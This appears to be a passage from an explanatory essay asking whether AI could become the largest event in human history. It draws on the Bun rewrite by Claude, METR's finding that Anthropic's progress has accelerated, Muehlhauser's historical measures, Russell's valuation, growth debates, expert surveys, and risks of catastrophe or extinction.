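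However, translating a program suits AI unusually well. The old version defined what the new one had to do, and existing tests could check the result automatically. The new code passed them all, but the developers later found 19 faults that the translation had introduced, which they say they have fixed. 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese report, describes an objection from Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig. People had not reviewed the new code, and Kelley asked why anyone should rely on tests that had missed the old version's bugs. Sumner also had an interest in the result, because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

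Writing the code was only part of the job. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that by 27 July, more than ten weeks after the new code had replaced the old in the project's main copy, Bun had still not made a stable release of it. Writing the code took eleven days, which is about 33 times as fast as the estimated year. But if that estimate covered everything up to release, the project was at most about four times as fast, because 85 days had passed since the start. Lockwood also found that the number of automated proposals for changes awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, perhaps because people could not review them as quickly as Claude wrote them. Anthropic's own coding tool already used the new version, though, so some people benefited from it before the stable release.

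### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a finding that concerns the first stage, invention. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

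The result depends partly on which models one includes. With models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to such tests than its rivals'. Other analyses of Anthropic's scores alone gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, progress would have become about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations.

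Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of that report and used one of its main indicators to calculate a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

The assessment is good evidence that one leading company's models have been improving faster than before at tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. It does not show that they are improving as quickly at open-ended research, or that the acceleration will continue. Narayanan and Kapoor meant their argument about adoption to hold however fast AI improves, so continued acceleration would not refute it. But in 2025 they also thought that researchers were far from building AI that could improve itself, and that judgement now looks much more doubtful.

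An AI company is also one of the easiest places to adopt AI. Its staff build the models, know their faults and can quickly change their own working habits. They can often test a new program the day they write it. Anthropic's experience suggests how much AI can speed up work when almost nothing delays its adoption. But a hospital would first have to satisfy its regulator, retrain its nurses and decide who is responsible for the AI's mistakes.

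## What would make AI the largest event in human history

Slow adoption would not stop AI from being the largest event in history, because the industrial revolution, the biggest economic change on record, also began slowly. The economist N. F. R. Crafts estimated that British income per person, in 1970 US dollars, rose from about $400 in 1760 to $430 in 1800, $500 in 1830 and $800 in 1860, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Growth was less than 0.2% a year over the first forty years, so someone born in 1760 would have seen average income rise by less than 8% by the age of forty. From 1830 to 1860, income grew by about 1.6% a year.

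"Event" is a loose word for what may be a long process. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes might be more likely than the usual picture of AI's arrival, a single great step when machines reach human level. But a slow process can contain a moment that settles how it will end. If one government gained permanent control of the strongest AI systems in a single week, most people's lives might look much the same a year later, yet historians would probably date the event to that week.

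It is more useful to measure an event by how far it changed the course of history from what would have happened without it than by everything that followed from it. If everything that followed counted, no event could be larger than an earlier one that led to it. Industry could not be larger than farming, which made it possible, and computers could not be larger than industry. The largest event would have to be the origin of our species, about 300,000 years ago. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an event, so researchers usually look for a bend in a long-run trend.

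### Six measures since 1000 BCE

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser tracked six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, military power, and the share of people living in a democracy. All six changed little for almost 3,000 years, then dramatically after about 1800.

Life expectancy at birth probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until the industrial revolution, and by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. World output per person, in 1990 dollars, was between about $90 and $200 until 1800. It reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000, more than thirty times its highest level before 1800. By Muehlhauser's estimate, the Black Death killed nearly 10% of the world's population, but it did not permanently change the trend in any of the six measures. He concluded that no other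 change in recorded history was remotely as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution.

The early figures are rough. Muehlhauser based the ancient part of the life expectancy line on historians' general view, and the estimates for energy and military power cover only the most developed regions. He found no long-run data on happiness or social life. He also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the changes, while admitting that this is hard to prove. Better data would probably not eliminate a thirtyfold rise, but they might show that happiness followed a very different path.

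Muehlhauser cites an estimate that curing all cancers would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, about a thirteenth of the 36-year rise since the industrial revolution. Matching that rise would mean increasing world life expectancy from about 73 to 109. AI could hardly achieve that by curing diseases one at a time, and would probably have to help scientists slow ageing itself.

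### Large changes that were not clearly good

Muehlhauser thought the beginning of farming was the best rival to the industrial revolution, but he said little about it because there is so little data from that time. Measured by proportional population growth, it was probably larger. The population grew more than a hundredfold, from perhaps a few million when farming began to about 600 million in 1700, and has grown about thirteenfold since.

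Population growth may not have made people's lives better. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed on his blog Cold Takes that quality of life fell noticeably when farming began, and that more people came to live under harsh hierarchies or in slavery. He stressed how little anyone knows about this period, and said better estimates of prehistoric life expectancy could change his mind.

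Historians also disagree about the early effects of industry. The World Economic Forum's *Did the industrial revolution make people shorter?* (2015) reports that some economists think wages rose too slowly to make up for the harm, leaving people who lived through the industrial revolution worse off than earlier generations. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes the opposite view, that workers were poor because of the thousands of years without industry. These views could both be right, since a mill worker in a Manchester slum in 1840 may have been worse off than her grandmother even though her descendants would live twice as long. AI might be good for later generations and bad for many of the people who live through its arrival.

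The origin of our species is harder to compare because there were no human living standards before it. It mainly changed which species held power. Humans drove many large animals to extinction and now decide where most of the others can live. If machines came to decide what happened to people, the change would be more like the origin of our species than like the industrial revolution, and it could happen without any rise in incomes. Price's phrase "once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event" fits this possibility better than it fits economic growth.

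| Measure | Farming | Industrial revolution | AI would be larger if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living standards | Probably fell at first | Output per person rose over thirtyfold by 2000, and life expectancy by about 36 years | People gained even more income or years of life |
| Growth rate | Rose from almost nothing to very little | Rose 10- to 20-fold | Growth rose by a still larger factor and stayed high |
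| Who holds power | Kings and landowners gained it | Industrial countries gained control of much of the world | Machines, or a few people who controlled them, gained power over everyone |
| Number of people | A few million to about 600 million | About 600 million to over 8 billion | Far more people lived in future, or far fewer |
| Human survival | No obvious effect | Led eventually to nuclear weapons | It ended humanity, or saved it |

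### Transformative AI

Researchers who want to compare AI with these earlier changes often use the term "transformative AI". Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

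- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that becomes the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at a similar cost to employing people.
- It could itself be the main cause of the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Transformative AI does not have to be AGI. A system that could only read scientific papers and design experiments might speed up science enough to qualify. Karnofsky also pointed out that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. If AI could do most of the world's paid work but the law kept it out of most workplaces, it would meet the detailed definition and might not meet the rough one.

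The term "transformative AI" has caused confusion because people use it for changes of very different sizes. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some mean a change like the one electricity brought, while others mean something more drastic. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that many people associated it with the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular phrase for a much smaller change than he and his colleagues meant. He also thought AI's impact might be more or less "locked in" well before it showed up in measures like his six.

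Benjamin Jones's threshold of a tenfold acceleration in growth can be compared with the industrial revolution, which raised growth 10- to 20-fold. If growth is now 2% a year, it was 0.1–0.2% before that rise, and output took 350 to 700 years to double. It now doubles in 35 years. A tenfold acceleration from there, to 20% a year, would cut the doubling time to less than four years, and the economy would grow more than tenfold between a child's fifth and eighteenth birthdays.

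A high growth rate produces a large change only if it lasts. Five years of growth at 20% a year would multiply output by only 2.5. Matching the thirtyfold rise that followed the industrial revolution would take about 19 years at that rate.

Speed can also matter in its own right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists advances made between 1925 and 2025, including penicillin, the computer and the atomic bomb, to show what a century of progress in a decade would mean. Such a decade would bring as much new technology as the past century did, but governments would have far less time to respond. They had more than twenty years between the first atomic bomb and the 1968 treaty to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and at ten times the speed they would have had just over two.

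### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

Russell estimated the monetary value of AI in his 2022 essay. He imagined AI raising everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living for a developed country, which he defined as being better off than 88% of Americans. World output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, a gain of $674 trillion a year.

To value a gain that continues for ever, economists discount future money, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 next year is worth $100 today. In trillions of dollars, the whole series of gains is then worth

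674/1.05 + 674/1.05² + 674/1.05³ + … = 674/0.05 = 13,480

or about $13.5 quadrillion. Russell calculated that the value would fall to $9.4 quadrillion if the technology took ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it took twenty.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% the gain would be worth $22.5 quadrillion, and at 10% only $6.7 quadrillion. The calculation assumes that world output would never grow without AI. If output instead grew by 3% a year, it would reach $750 trillion after about 77 years, and AI's advantage would then disappear. The gain up to that point would still be worth about $11.6 quadrillion, because discounting gives later years little weight.

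Russell leaves the cost of building the machines out of his figure and assumes there would be enough materials and energy for everyone to live like a well-off American. On the other hand, he assumes only wider use of existing technology, not revolutionary inventions.

Russell's tenfold rise would be no larger in proportion than one that has already happened, since he notes that world output per person also rose tenfold between 1820 and 2010. The estimates Muehlhauser used show a much bigger rise, partly because economists disagree about how to value goods that did not exist before. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap antibiotic would probably cure today. The speed of Russell's scenario would be new. A tenfold rise takes growth of about 1.2% a year over 190 years, but about 26% a year over ten.

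Money is also an incomplete measure of how much better off people would be. Muehlhauser pointed out that $500 does more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone on $50,000 a year. It would raise the first person's income by two-thirds and the second's by 1%, but both gains would add the same amount to Russell's total. The total would be the same if a few owners of AI companies received all the gains. Ruan added that the price of a plentiful digital good may fall almost to zero even if its benefit is immense.

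The method is least reliable for valuing human survival. If humanity died out, the world would lose $76 trillion of output a year forever, which is worth about $1.5 quadrillion at a 5% discount rate, only a ninth of Russell's $13.5 quadrillion gain. By this arithmetic, it would be worth building AI that had an 89% chance of killing everyone and an 11% chance of making everyone rich. Russell doesn't suggest this, and much of his work is about preventing such a disaster. But anyone who uses his figure to argue for taking risks needs a separate way to value human lives.

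### The dispute over explosive growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of at least 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti cite his report, and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among works that highlight the possibility of AI causing such growth.

The basic argument starts from the shortage of workers. A company that doubles its machines but not its staff usually gets less than twice the output, and no country can double its workforce in a few years. If AI and robots could do all the work, however, the economy could manufacture its own workers. Output would then be proportional to the number of machines, and the number of machines would grow each year by

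*g* = *sA* − *d*

where *A* is the value of output per dollar of machines, *s* is the share of output that goes into building more machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wear out. If a dollar's worth of machines produced 50 cents of output a year, half of the output went into new machines and 5% of machines wore out, the economy would grow by 20% a year. AI researchers would also improve the machines, which would raise *A* and make growth accelerate.

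This argument depends on machines doing nearly everything. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they thought nobody could yet be highly confident of it. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would slow production.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was far lower. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Acemoglu limited his estimate to ten years, while Davidson asked what much more advanced AI might do at any time this century, so their views conflict less than their figures appear to.

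Charles Jones takes a position between them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects the tasks that machines cannot do to delay most of the gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes his main historical evidence, which is that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not change that rate.

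This record may mean that AI, like electricity, will not speed up growth, or that growth would have slowed without each of these inventions. If the second is true, AI could be as important as electricity without bending the trend, and a search for bends, like Muehlhauser's, would miss it.

Charles Jones also calculated, as an illustration, that total output would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs. This assumes very strong bottlenecks. The type of average used in Benjamin Jones's research model gives a 19% rise when *θ* is −4, but a doubling when *θ* is −1. Even a doubling would be far smaller than the thirtyfold rise after the industrial revolution, so for AI to be the larger event on this measure, it would have to take over most physical work too.

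Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures, using numbers they describe as preliminary. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite in about 2060. The blogger Bayesian Investor reports that growth in this second simulation reaches 13% in 2040, but personally expects at least 30% by then.

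AI's largest effect may be on health rather than output. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that research with AI could give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that this might matter more than growth. That gain would match the rise in life expectancy since the industrial revolution, even if output kept growing at 2%.

### Expert surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel how important AI will be compared with earlier technologies. The panel began in 2025 with 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. It also included 60 "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

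The panel uses a scale of importance on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as farming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives these average probabilities for the level AI will reach by 2040:

| | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
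| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

The public expected less than experts did. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach at least level 9, compared with 32% in the 2025 survey that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Among experts who answered both the first survey and this one, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

To be the largest event in history, AI would have to surpass farming and the industrial revolution. Both are level 9, so AI would have to be near the top of that level or above it. The experts' answers therefore imply a probability between 11% and 35% that this will happen by 2040. The answers don't cover later dates, so someone who expects AI's effects to take 50 years could answer "level 8" and still think that AI will eventually be the largest event.

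The experts behind these averages also disagreed widely. In the 2025 survey, a quarter of them expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. The panel answered the 2026 survey before AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics that autumn, and some members may have changed their minds since.

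### Henry Adams's straight line

People have often believed they were living at the turning point of history, and most of them must have been wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology in general and then to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that by 2025 progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Good's guess that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978 was a similar mistake.

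Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect AI to transform society have a lot to prove: that a machine can be intelligent, that we could recognise an intelligent machine, that the long-run pattern of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. They also warn that expecting this transformation could help cause it, since companies and governments that think it is inevitable will race to achieve it first.

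These demands are reasonable to make of someone who predicts endless acceleration, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on that prediction. If AI learned to do most paid work and then never improved again, it could still transform the economy. The proofs of 2026 also make it hard to maintain that a machine cannot do difficult intellectual work, whether or not it understands what it is doing.

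Karnofsky answered the objection that such a transition would be unprecedented by pointing out that two have happened in the last 10,000 years or so, one of them within the last 300. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks another transition is impossible, but it does not make one likely in any particular period. An average of one every 5,000 years gives a chance of about 0.4% in any 20-year period. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, which is at least 25 times as high, and the difference has to come from evidence about AI itself.

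People have also failed to notice large changes under way. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, early in the industrial revolution, and gave little sign of expecting the enormous rise in incomes that followed. Adams was wrong about infinity but right that he lived in an extraordinary period, since output per person rose almost tenfold over the twentieth century. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of predictions of endless acceleration, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72% of people. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans are now online. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust precise dates and smooth curves, including curves that level off, but they are little evidence of whether AI will be important.

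### The largest event with none of the benefits

If AI killed everyone, all of Muehlhauser's measures of well-being would fall to zero. Wars and plagues have killed as much as a tenth of humanity, but the survivors always rebuilt. Extinction would therefore be the largest event in human history on almost any measure, and it could happen before AI had cured any disease or lifted anyone out of poverty.

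AI might become the largest event in human history without being superintelligent. A small group might use AI with narrow skills in biology to design and release several deadly viruses at once. Charles Jones points out that bottlenecks, which delay AI's benefits, may bring its dangers forward. A new medicine helps patients only if every step from the laboratory to the clinic works, whereas an attacker can cause a disaster by defeating a single safeguard, such as the security of a laboratory that stores viruses. The largest harms could therefore come before the largest benefits.

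A catastrophe could be as large as the industrial revolution without killing everyone. Muehlhauser guessed that he would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal of human progress if an event killed at least 15% of the world's population, then about 1.1 billion people. He admitted the threshold was somewhat arbitrary, because nothing so deadly has happened in recorded history. He also thought a worldwide authoritarian government could do comparable damage with far fewer deaths.

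The loss would be greater if future people count. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. If humanity survived for another million years with today's population and an average lifespan of 80, about 100 trillion more people would live, nearly a thousand times as many as have lived so far. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss if people who could have existed never do. But even if only people alive at the time count, more than eight billion would die.

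AI could affect survival just as much by preventing a disaster. If it helped scientists stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, all future lives would depend on that help. But income and life expectancy would continue as before, and people might never know how large the event had been.
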